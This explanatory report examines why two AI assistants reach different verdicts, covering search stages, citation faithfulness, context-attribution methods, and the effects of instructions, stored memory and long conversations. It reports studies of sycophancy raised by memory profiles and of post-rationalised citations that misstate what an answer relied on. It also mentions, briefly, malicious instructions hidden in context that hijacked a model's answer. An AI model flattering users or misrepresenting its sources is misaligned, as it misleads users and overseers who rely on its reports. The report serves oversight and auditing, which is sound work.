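| **GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7** | 65% | 0.52 |
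| **GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro** | 65% | 0.46 |
| **Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro** | 53% | 0.34 |

By this measure, adding search to Gemini changed its verdicts nearly as much as switching from GPT-5.4 to Claude did. Each system judged each claim only once, so an unknown part of Gemini's 25% difference would have appeared even without search.

Some of the claims look like cases of missing documents. Both systems with search answered True to the claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had been nominated for the 2026 Nobel Peace Prize, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini, without search, answered False. A claim about a company's 2026 funding round split the systems in the same way. But Lenz took its published examples from the claims with the widest disagreement and did not check what the systems had retrieved. *Look It Up* (2025) compared models with and without their built-in search and found that search rarely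 turned a right answer wrong but left many wrong answers uncorrected.

All five models could search in Lenz's August 2026 study, yet they were unanimous on only 37% of claims, leaving 63% without unanimity, compared with 67% in May. The four-point difference does not measure the effect of search, because Lenz had collected a new set of claims, switched to newer models and replaced its four labels with five. It had also begun to define the labels and ask for reasoning before the verdict, whereas in May it had asked only for a label.

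The share of claims on which one model answered True and another answered False fell from 21% to 3% between the two studies. Search may well have helped by supplying recent news, but the extra label and the reasoning could also have reduced these clashes. Both studies' published examples include a claim about whether a gender-equality index offers a downloadable dataset with a field called "required annual change". In May, the three models without search answered True or Mostly True, and the two with search answered False. In August, when all five could search, Grok 4.5 answered True, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered False, and the other two gave verdicts in between.

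Neither study had an answer key, so neither can show whether search improved the verdicts. The August study also has smaller flaws. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer to 145 claims, so Lenz put those to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In ten of the 5,000 runs, a model cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim. The lead author is the chief executive of Lenz, a fact-checking company with an interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot. Lenz has published the data, so others can check the counts.

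Label thresholds account for some of the disagreement, and the August verdicts put a rough size on it:

| | True | Mostly True | Mixed | Mostly False | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 60% | 7% | 4% | 5% | 23% |
| **Sonar Deep Research** | 32% | 28% | 12% | 16% | 11% |

Out of every 100 claims, Gemini labeled 28 more True than Sonar did, and 12 more False. Sonar must have given those claims other labels, so the two models had to disagree on at least 40% of claims, even if they ranked every claim in the same order from truest to falsest. They disagreed on 51%. Merging True with Mostly True, and False with Mostly False, lowers the unavoidable disagreement to about 8%.

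Some of this gap could come from the documents each model found, but the May study suggests that it comes mainly from the models themselves. Search raised Gemini's use of the two middle labels only from 6% to 13%. Sonar Pro, which also searched, used them for 39% of claims, and Claude Opus 4.7 used them for 45% without searching. An overseer who sees "True" from one assistant and "Mostly True" from another should therefore merge the labels before looking for a missing document.

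### Where two searches can diverge

When a document does seem to be missing, the remedy depends on where the search lost it. Suppose again that A found the withdrawal notice and B didn't:

| Stage | How B could miss the notice | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether to search** | B answers from memory | The log of calls to the search tool |
| **Query** | B searches for the brand name, but the notice gives only the licence number | The exact text of every query |
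| **Index** | B's search service has no copy of the notice | Usually no log; a search for the notice's exact title is a fair test |
| **Ranking** | The notice comes 30th and B receives ten results | The full ranked list, including results B never received |
| **Pages opened** | B receives a short excerpt and never opens the notice | The log of page requests, including failed ones |
| **Date** | B searched before the notice appeared, or read an old copy | The time of the search and the saved text of each page |

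Systems differ widely in whether they search at all. Kirsten and colleagues asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. GPT-4o, which could choose whether to search, never did and got every answer right, while Gemini searched every time. But GPT-4o's tendency not to search made its answers worse on current events. When asked for the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death, it had no recent information and reported that he was alive. An answer without links suggests that the system didn't search, but only the log can confirm it.

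If both systems searched, their queries may have differed. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues grouped each engine's answers by question and country, which gave 400 groups per engine. Perplexity used a single query throughout the group in 298 of them, and ChatGPT in only 2. ChatGPT can thus run a different search each time a user asks the same thing. (Its lists still varied when the query and cited websites matched, so different searches are only part of the explanation.)

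A search service can only find pages in its index, the stored collection it looks through. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*, that both Google Search and AI Overviews cited but Gemini never did. All of them had told Google's AI crawler not to access their sites. If the only report of a withdrawal were on one of those sites, Gemini couldn't cite it, however well it worded the query. This wouldn't be obvious from a log, because a page missing from the index looks the same as one that ranked too low to appear.

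Search services also rank results differently. Selvam and Ghosh found that, among results whose excerpts supported the right answer, half of Tavily's were ranked first, compared with only 13% of Brave's and Firecrawl's. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, gives every model the same search engine in its search test so that such differences don't distort the comparison.

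A system may also receive the right page in its results and never open it. The agent in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment opened at least one page for 65% of questions when it searched with Brave and 81% when it searched with Firecrawl. For one question, the agent had to find how many times the singer Blake Shelton had won a television contest between 2015 and 2023. One excerpt in the results listed the five seasons he won in that period, but others nearby gave his lifetime total of nine. The agent answered nine without opening a page. Selvam and Ghosh could reconstruct this because they had recorded every query, result, page request and prompt. An overseer should ask a provider for the same records.

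A page's date matters most when the facts are changing. *Navigating the Shift* measured the age of the pages each system cited about cars. The median was 148 days for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 217 for Perplexity and 493 for Google Search, counting only pages whose date the researchers could find. A page may also change after a system has read it, so a saved copy is better evidence than a link.

API logs are an imperfect substitute for logs from the chatbot's website. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports on a test in which the API cited the same websites as ChatGPT more often than it cited the same pages. An overseer investigating a particular answer needs the log of that answer, because a new search through the API may retrieve different documents.

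The log may also show that B received the notice and still got the answer wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their system had labelled "not enough information" although the annotators had found enough to support or refute them. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide on 15 of these, and on the other 18 it reached a verdict that an automatic check then overruled. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. Another search would not have corrected the answer, because the model already had the sentence that refuted this claim. It reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The check found no passage that supported the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

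## Which passages did each answer depend on?

Even if the logs show that both assistants received the withdrawal notice, B's answer may not have depended on it. The citations that most AI search products attach to their answers aren't enough to tell whether it did, because they omit most of what the searches returned and can include pages that made no difference to the answer.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots cited between 1.7% and 40% of the pages their searches returned, depending on the platform and the set-up. Any of the uncited pages could still have shaped the answer.

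Layout and chance also affect which pages a model cites. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took 113 pairs of pages that a GPT-5.4 search agent had found, where both pages in each pair appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, and had the model write its answer again with everything else unchanged. The version with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer, from a base of roughly 2.7, while the total number of citations didn't rise. When they reran a sample with nothing changed, the model switched between citing and not citing the page in 15% of cases.

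### Support and dependence

Suppose B remembers from training that the tablet is on sale, answers "no", and then links to a price list that agrees. The price list supports the answer, but the answer didn't depend on it, because B would have said no anyway. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) The paper counts a citation as faithful only if the source supports the statement and also helped to cause it. A reader who checks the link can confirm that the price list supports the answer, but can't tell whether B relied on it.

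Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a large model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered real search questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and ran the model again. If the other passage was relevant but previously uncited, the model now cited it 57% of the time, compared with 12% for random passages. The paper's headline finding, that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, comes from this test.

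*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The rates were 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 2.9% on passages from the wider web. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

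Several differences between the experiments could explain the lower rates. They used different models and citation rules. Command R+ could cite several sources for one phrase, so it could cite a planted passage alongside the real source. Qwen had to choose one source per sentence, so it could cite the planted passage only in place of the real one. The scoring also differed. Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer (63% to 70% of them), whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. Counting the missing cases as failures would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%, so the scoring explains only part of the gap.

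Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control without the planted words, but that control can't explain the lower rates. Removing the words restores the original context, in which the model hadn't cited that passage, so the control rate is zero by design.

Both figures measure how often planted words attract a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that the answer didn't depend on. A model that moves its citation to a cartoon is probably matching words, which is a reason to distrust its other citations, but its original answer may well have depended on the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model told to answer from the passages could also be following its instructions when it cites the altered one, because that passage does contain the words.

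Some evidence of word-matching comes from inside a model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) compared runs of Llama-3.1-8B with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activations from one run to the other to see which ones changed the decision to cite. The decision relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the most decisive parts. This suggests that the decision to cite can be partly separate from answering, at least in one small model with short, single-fact documents.

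### Removing one passage at a time

Context attribution ignores the model's own citations and measures how much each passage in the context changed the probability of the answer. In the simplest version, leave-one-out, the overseer removes one passage and recalculates the probability of the answer that the model originally gave. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage i as:

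score(i) = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except i)

A positive score means that the passage made the answer more likely. The software feeds the model its original answer and reads off the probability of every token, rather than having the model write a new answer each time. This takes one pass through the model for each passage, plus one for the full context.

In an invented example, Model A said that a regulator had withdrawn a tablet. Its context held four passages: the regulator's notice, a news report of the withdrawal, an old price list that still includes the tablet, and a general leaflet on blood pressure.

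| Passages in the context | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| **All four** | .90 |
| **Without the notice** | .90 |
| **Without the news report** | .90 |
| **Without the price list** | .95 |
| **Without the leaflet** | .90 |
| **Without the notice and the news report** | .10 |

The leave-one-out scores are 0 for the notice, the news report and the leaflet, and −0.05 for the price list, even though the answer depends on having either the notice or the news report. Either one is enough, so removing only one has no effect, but removing both almost always changes the answer. Search results often contain several pages that report the same fact, so an overseer should expect this problem regularly.

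### Removing passages at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, introduced context attribution under that name, along with a method that removes many passages at once:

1. Divide the context into pieces, usually sentences, and choose the statement to explain.
2. Remove each piece with a probability of one half, and calculate the probability p that the model would still produce the original statement. Repeat this with new random removals, typically 32 times.
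3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds have no limits, so a straight-line formula suits them better.
4. Fit the formula below, in which x is 1 if a piece was in the context and 0 if it wasn't.

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights w are the attribution scores. ContextCite fits them with the lasso, which penalises the size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works well if a statement depends on only a few pieces. The number of random removals needed then grows mainly with the number of pieces that matter and only slowly with the length of the context. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

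With only four passages, the overseer can run all 16 combinations. We assume that the leaflet never matters and that the price list always lowers the log-odds by the same amount. Without the lasso's penalty, the weights are 2.2 for the notice, 2.2 for the news report, −0.7 for the price list and 0 for the leaflet. Removing the notice lowers the log-odds by 4.4 if the news report is also missing, but doesn't change them if the news report is present. The weight of 2.2 is the average of these two effects.

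Random removal therefore finds both of the passages that leave-one-out missed. But a formula that adds up separate effects can't represent that either passage is enough on its own. It predicts a probability of .75 when only the notice is missing (the true figure is .90) and .25 when both are missing (the true figure is .10). Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this kind of failure when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest setting aside a few random removals and checking how well the formula predicts them.

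In tests on two small models and three sets of tasks, ContextCite with 32 removals did at least as well as leave-one-out, and better than using the model's attention weights. The researchers also hid malicious instructions in the context. When one took over the model's answer, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential piece of the context more than 95% of the time.

### Cheaper and more accurate methods

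ContextCite needs at least 32 extra passes for every answer, so later work has focused on reducing the computation. Liu and colleagues sped up leave-one-out more than 300-fold by reusing earlier computations, testing whole paragraphs before sentences, and using a small model in place of a large one from the same family.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) returns to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. A model has many attention heads, each of which draws on the text differently, and averaging them gives unreliable scores. The paper's method, AT2, uses random removals to learn which heads to rely on. After that, it is about as accurate as ContextCite with many removals, and it scores a new answer in less than half the time of a single pass. Learning takes about 64,000 passes for each model, so AT2 is worthwhile only for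 an overseer who investigates many answers from the same system. It also requires access to the model's internals.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026), Liaw, Mehta and colleagues introduced the first of these methods with a guarantee on its accuracy. The method estimates all the leave-one-out scores to within a chosen error, and the number of evaluations it needs depends on that error but not on the length of the context. They also proved that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between many pieces of text have little effect. So far they have tested the method on a model with one billion parameters.

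Speeding up leave-one-out doesn't help it handle duplicates. In the tablet example, an accurate estimate would still give the notice and the news report scores of zero. The Shapley value, the same average that divides the credit in a swap experiment, gives each of them 2.2 on the log-odds scale. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies it to retrieved documents, but the number of combinations doubles with each added document, reaching 64 with six. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) reduces the computation by using similarities between documents. An overseer can use the same idea without special software by grouping the passages that state the same fact and removing the whole group.

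### Comparing the two answers

To explain a disagreement, the overseer should attribute A's answer to A's passages and B's answer to B's passages, then compare the results. For a yes-or-no question, the easiest method is to measure the log-odds of "yes" in both systems, even though B answered no. In either system, passages with positive scores then push the answer towards yes, and those with negative scores push it towards no. The sizes of the scores are harder to compare, because a model that tends towards extreme probabilities has larger scores throughout.

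The two answers may depend on different passages. Suppose A's yes depends on the notice and B's no on the price list. If B never received the notice, the search caused the disagreement. If B received it but gave it little weight, more searching won't help. The overseer can remove the price list and see whether B changes its answer. If it does, B was choosing between conflicting documents, and the overseer can decide between them by checking their dates.

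Both answers may instead depend on the same passage, which the two models read differently. The notice might state that the regulator has withdrawn all batches made before March. A takes this as a withdrawal, and B takes it to mean that the tablet is still on sale. Attribution is especially useful here because it finds the passage behind a wrong answer as well as a right one. A search for supporting sources might find nothing for the wrong answer, since no passage supports it. The overseer then has a single sentence to read instead of twenty pages. (Scoring individual words can narrow it down further, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the formula predicts less well for words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.)

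If B says no whatever the overseer removes, it may be answering from memory. But low attribution scores are weak evidence of this, because a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that it states something the model already knew. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, on models before and after training them on some of the facts in the context. The methods ranked the same passages very differently after the training. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The researchers also tried to adapt the methods to tell whether a fact came from the context or the weights, and concluded that the scores can't show this.

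A better test for memory is to remove all the documents at once. If B still says no, it didn't need any of them. It may still have used them, though, if one agreed with what it already knew. To check, the overseer can put the documents back and change the relevant fact, for example by editing every page that lists the tablet as available. If B's answer changes, B was using the documents even though it could have answered without them. If the answer doesn't change, B was most likely relying on memory, but it may have been relying on other text in its context, such as a stored note about the pharmacist's country. The overseer can test this by removing that text too.

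### Where removal can mislead

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences around it. Suppose a page reads, "The 5 mg tablet has been withdrawn. The 10 mg tablet is unaffected. It remains on sale." Removing the second sentence makes "It" refer to the 5 mg tablet. The answer may then change because of this confusion rather than because it depended on what the removed sentence said. Removing whole paragraphs reduces this problem but shows less precisely which text the answer depended on.

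Attribution can also miss a passage that an answer depends on indirectly. An assistant might write, "The regulator cancelled the licence in May. Pharmacies can therefore no longer sell the tablet." If the overseer attributes only the second sentence, the notice may get a low score, because the model can derive that sentence from the first. Attributing the first sentence as well fixes this. Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed that AT2 can trace an answer to particular steps in it.

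A document can also matter because it led the system to search for something else. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, studied a search agent that had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent used the name in its next search and found the party. To measure how often this happens, they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. For 35.7% of the documents, the deletion made the run worse on balance, even though the document by itself didn't help a model answer the question. That figure includes tiny effects, some of which may be run-to-run variation. Still, an overseer who tests only the final answer could miss the document that sent A to the withdrawal notice.

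The biggest practical obstacle is that all the methods above that score passages need the probability of a fixed answer, which a chatbot's website doesn't show. An overseer can estimate it by asking repeatedly and counting how often the answer is yes, but 32 random removals with 20 runs each come to 640 requests per system. Even then, each estimated probability near one half has a margin of error of about ±0.22. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that needs only text. It trains a separate model on a system's prompts and responses to estimate which sentences influenced which. Once trained, this model needs no further requests to the system, but each system needs its own model, and the scores are predictions about the system rather than measurements of it.

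If B's answer seems to rest on the price list, the pharmacist can test that without scoring every sentence. With web search off, the pharmacist can paste B's pages into a new chat and ask the question five times, then do the same with the price list left out. If B says no every time with the price list and yes every time without it, the answer depended on the price list, whichever pages B cited.

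## How do instructions, conversation history and stored memory change an answer?

Removing the price list won't change B's answer if the answer comes from a stored note that the pharmacist works in Canada. B didn't get that note from a search, and the pharmacist may have forgotten it exists.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how such notes usually reach the model. The product extracts facts about the user from past conversations and saves them as short pieces of text. When a new conversation starts, it inserts the saved text into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Opening a new chat therefore clears the conversation but leaves the notes in place.

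### Instructions

Instructions can change a model's verdicts without making it any better at telling one case from another. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models a mixture of harmful and harmless requests under 72 different system prompts. Some prompts told the model to answer whenever possible, and others told it to refuse anything risky, to ask for clarification or to rely only on evidence. They then calculated two quantities from signal detection theory:

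d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A high d′ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests well, and a low c means it refuses readily.

The average threshold for refusing, c, was .30 with prompts that stressed refusing and .55 with prompts that stressed answering. All 13 models shifted in the same direction. At a d′ of 2.4, about average for the study, a model with a c of .30 refuses 82% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, while a model with a c of .55 refuses 74% and 4%. After accounting for the other factors, prompt type explained 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% in d′, which measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence comes mostly from open models, because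 GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only about 30 of the requests.

Two assistants, A and B, could both know about a recall of a few batches and disagree only because A's developer told it to flag every possible safety problem and B's developer told it not to alarm people. Giving both assistants the same instructions could end the disagreement.

The wording of an instruction may matter less than its meaning. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models used people's earlier answers to predict how those people would answer survey questions. Four wordings of the same instruction gave similar results, but an instruction to contradict the earlier answers pushed agreement between models and people below chance (a kappa below zero).

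### Stored memory and user profiles

A user profile can change an answer's tone, reasons or verdict. Two assistants contradict each other only if their verdicts differ, so it matters which of the three a study measured.

*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's reasoning changes when it is told something about the user. The researchers collected 422 questions that have no single right answer and for which the asker's identity shouldn't matter. Four models answered each question twice, once without any information about the user and once after a line that mentioned an attribute such as age, occupation or disability. Another model labelled each step of the written reasoning by the kind of value it appealed to. One of the study's two drift scores lines up the two sequences of labels and measures the proportion that differ. If the labels are "protective, practical, protective"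 without the line about the user and "personal, practical, personal" with it, two of the three steps differ and the score is .67.

All ten attributes raised drift significantly in all four models, while meaningless additions such as filler words and extra punctuation did not. The effects ranged from about 0.35 standard deviations in GPT-OSS-120B to 0.98 in Qwen3-4B (0.5 is conventionally considered medium and 0.8 large). However, the final answers often remained plausible, and the score doesn't measure how many of them recommended something different. An overseer could miss this drift completely when comparing only the verdicts, or mistake it for a disagreement when comparing the reasoning.

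Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, came closer to measuring verdicts. They recorded two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students, who sent 90 messages each on average. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong. The models answered without any context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile condensed from those conversations:

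| | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| **GPT 4.1 Mini** | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| **GPT 5.1** | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Unrelated, computer-generated conversations of the same length also raised sycophancy, by 9 points in Gemini, 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini and 15 in Llama, so much of the effect of a student's own conversations may come from having more text in the context.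 Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it produced gibberish with many of the longer contexts and the researchers had to exclude them. The models all date from 2025, and they differ so much that an overseer should test the current model instead of assuming a typical effect.

The same students rated how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. Adding a student's history made no significant difference on average. But when the model could infer the student's politics very accurately from that history, the explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale.

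Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT's own memory feature. They gave ChatGPT opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters on abortion, gun rights, diversity programmes and vaccination, either through memory or through custom instructions, a settings box in which users describe themselves. Then they asked it eight questions on other subjects.

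Some answers changed in substance. Asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended border security to the Republican persona with custom instructions and clean energy to the Democratic one. Other answers changed only in emphasis. ChatGPT told every persona that voter registration should be necessary, but it left out the problems with the current system when answering Republican personas. Answers about the effects of climate change and recent scientific developments hardly differed.

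The study's word counts are weak evidence that the profiles caused these differences. The Republican and Democratic answers produced through memory shared 24% of their distinct words on average. But two sets of answers for the same Republican persona, one produced through memory and the other through custom instructions, shared only 23%. ChatGPT also answered most questions only once in each set-up, so the study can't show how much those answers vary from run to run. The recurring themes are more convincing evidence. Border security, for example, came up again when the same persona asked how to improve the world.

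A user's history can also make a model answer factual questions wrongly. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, attribute an error to personalisation if the model answers correctly without the user's history and wrongly with it. In one simulation, small models played students who consulted larger models about facts they didn't know. The students' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger model had a user's history in its context. All the models were open and fairly small, so the figure may not apply to leading assistants.

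The failure rates in *PersistBench* are far higher. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97% on questions where a stored belief could bias the answer, and 53% on questions where an irrelevant memory could intrude. But the researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. The rates are evidence that almost any model can fail in this way, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

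### Long conversations

A long conversation can change a model's position even if nothing is stored in memory. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two opposing statements before and after another task. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its choice on 54.7% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%. Reading long political texts changed 27.2% of Grok 4's answers to political questions and 13.5% of GPT-5's. Fewer answers changed, between 1.7% and 10.8%, when models did their own research on the web.

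These figures include any run-to-run variation. That variation can't have been large for GPT-5 on the political questions, since only 1.7% of its answers changed after research. It could have been larger in the debates, because the researchers picked safety questions that one model answered and another refused, and many of those were probably close calls. But GPT-5 also moved by an average of 29 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, which is more than close calls alone can explain.

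A pharmacist who argues with A for ten messages and then asks B the same question in a new chat is therefore comparing two conversation histories as well as two assistants. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) describes how a model's wrong answer can also affect later answers if the product saves it in long-term memory. If B once wrongly said that the tablet was still on sale and the product saved this, B could repeat the mistake in every new chat.

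### When a document contradicts the model

The surrounding text also affects whether a model accepts a document that contradicts what it learned in training. Researchers call such a contradiction a knowledge conflict, and their findings have seemed inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, but Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models accepted it about 96% of the time.

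Jeripity Venkata argues that such studies tested different situations. The experiment with 100 questions described earlier was one part of this work, which used 450 questions and 9,970 requests in all. In the main part, each model saw a sentence containing a wrong answer, either with the question alone or after it had already answered the question in the same conversation. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, with the earlier experiment in the last column:

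| | Sentence and question only | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Most of the models resisted a wrong answer more when they had already given their own, especially on well-known subjects. Claude gave up its own answer 95% of the time on obscure subjects and 72% of the time on famous ones. For Claude and GPT-5.5, it mattered that the model had actually given its answer in the conversation. When the user only wrote "You said" followed by that answer, Claude still adopted the wrong one 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. The two open models became more resistant even then, with the rate falling to 70.0% for Llama and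 80.2% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rate fell further, to 53.4%, when it had given the answer itself, but this overstates its resistance because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

This framework offers an explanation for the gap between the older results. Longpre and colleagues replaced names in existing passages, so the rest of each passage still fitted the original answer. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to this difference in quality, which is plausible, but the new experiments used only single sentences and so didn't test it. Other studies found that models are less likely to adopt a contradicting document's answer when they have also seen a document that agrees with them. That resembles the table's middle column, where the model's own answer competes with the document.

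The percentages warrant caution. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases the sentence had no correct answer to override. The wrong answers in the sentences were also random picks from the right category, and some were absurd. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model could reject that without being able to name the real father. Without the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence, the measured link between fame and resistance was less than half as strong, though still significant. The study also has a single author, and its discussion section gives GPT-5.5's rate on famous facts as 94.6%, while the results give 71.0%.

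If B has already answered no, the pharmacist should show it the notice in a new chat instead of arguing in the old one. B may well accept the notice there, but it would probably accept a forged one too.

The order of the documents can also matter. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave small open models a written summary and a series of measurements that pointed to opposite conclusions. The models were generally more accurate when the correct source came last. They were also better at preferring recent evidence than at discounting evidence marked as unreliable. A pharmacist who pastes in both the notice and the price list should try both orders.

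### Measuring how far a text moves an answer

A text can make an answer more or less likely without changing the one that the model usually gives. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure this with a persuasion score, which compares the probabilities of all possible answers before and after adding the text:

persuasion = Σ p(answer with text) × ln [p(answer with text) / p(answer without text)]

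The sum runs over the possible answers, and a score of 0 means that the text changed nothing. Suppose B says yes with a probability of .5 when it has no documents. The notice raises this to .9, and the price list lowers it to .1. The notice scores .9 × ln(.9/.5) + .1 × ln(.1/.5), or about 0.37. The price list also scores 0.37. (Strictly, the starting point in the definition is an average over all the texts under comparison, which is again .5 if these two are equally likely.)

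A question's susceptibility is its average score over many texts, and it measures how easily the context can change the answer. Du and colleagues expected questions about familiar people and places to be less susceptible than questions about invented ones. In the model they examined most closely, questions about familiar people and places were significantly less susceptible for 73 of 122 topics when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no.

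The notice and the price list get the same score even though they push B in opposite directions. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, therefore proposed a targeted persuasion score, which measures how much closer a text brings the model to a chosen answer. In the simplest version, this is the change in that answer's probability:

targeted persuasion = p(target with text) − p(target without text)

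With "yes" as the target, the notice scores +.4 and the price list −.4.

Another version also counts partial movement toward the target. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose B rates a claim on a five-point scale from False to True, and a document shifts all of B's probability from False to Mostly True. If the target is True, the simple version gives 0, because B still never answers True. The distance version gives .75, because B has moved three of the four steps from False to True.

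These scores can reveal effects that don't appear in the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen models ten film reviews, nine positive and one negative, and asked for a rating. The negative review affected the scores more at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle, but the models' most likely rating didn't show this pattern.

The original persuasion score is awkward to estimate by counting answers, because the formula divides by zero if B never says yes without the notice. The simple targeted score is the share of yes answers with the notice minus the share without it. If B says yes in one of ten runs without the notice and nine of ten with it, the score is +.8, with a margin of error of about ±.26. An overseer comparing two assistants should also check how often each says yes without the notice, because a system that already does so 90% of the time can't score above +.1,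 however strongly the notice affects it.

### Testing the surrounding text

The simplest test is to repeat the question in a new chat with memory and custom instructions switched off, or from a new account. If the answer changes, the pharmacist can restore the original settings and remove one element at a time. Here is an invented set of results for B, with ten runs in each set-up:

| Set-up | "Yes" answers |
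|---|---|
| **New chat, usual settings** | 1 |
| **Memory and custom instructions off** | 9 |
| **Usual settings, note about Canada deleted** | 9 |
| **Usual settings, note about writing style deleted** | 1 |

The note about Canada caused the "no" answer, which could still be correct if the tablet is still on sale there. The pharmacist should name the country in the question and ask both assistants again. If no single deletion changes the answer, two notes may contain the same information, and the pharmacist should delete both, as with duplicate documents.

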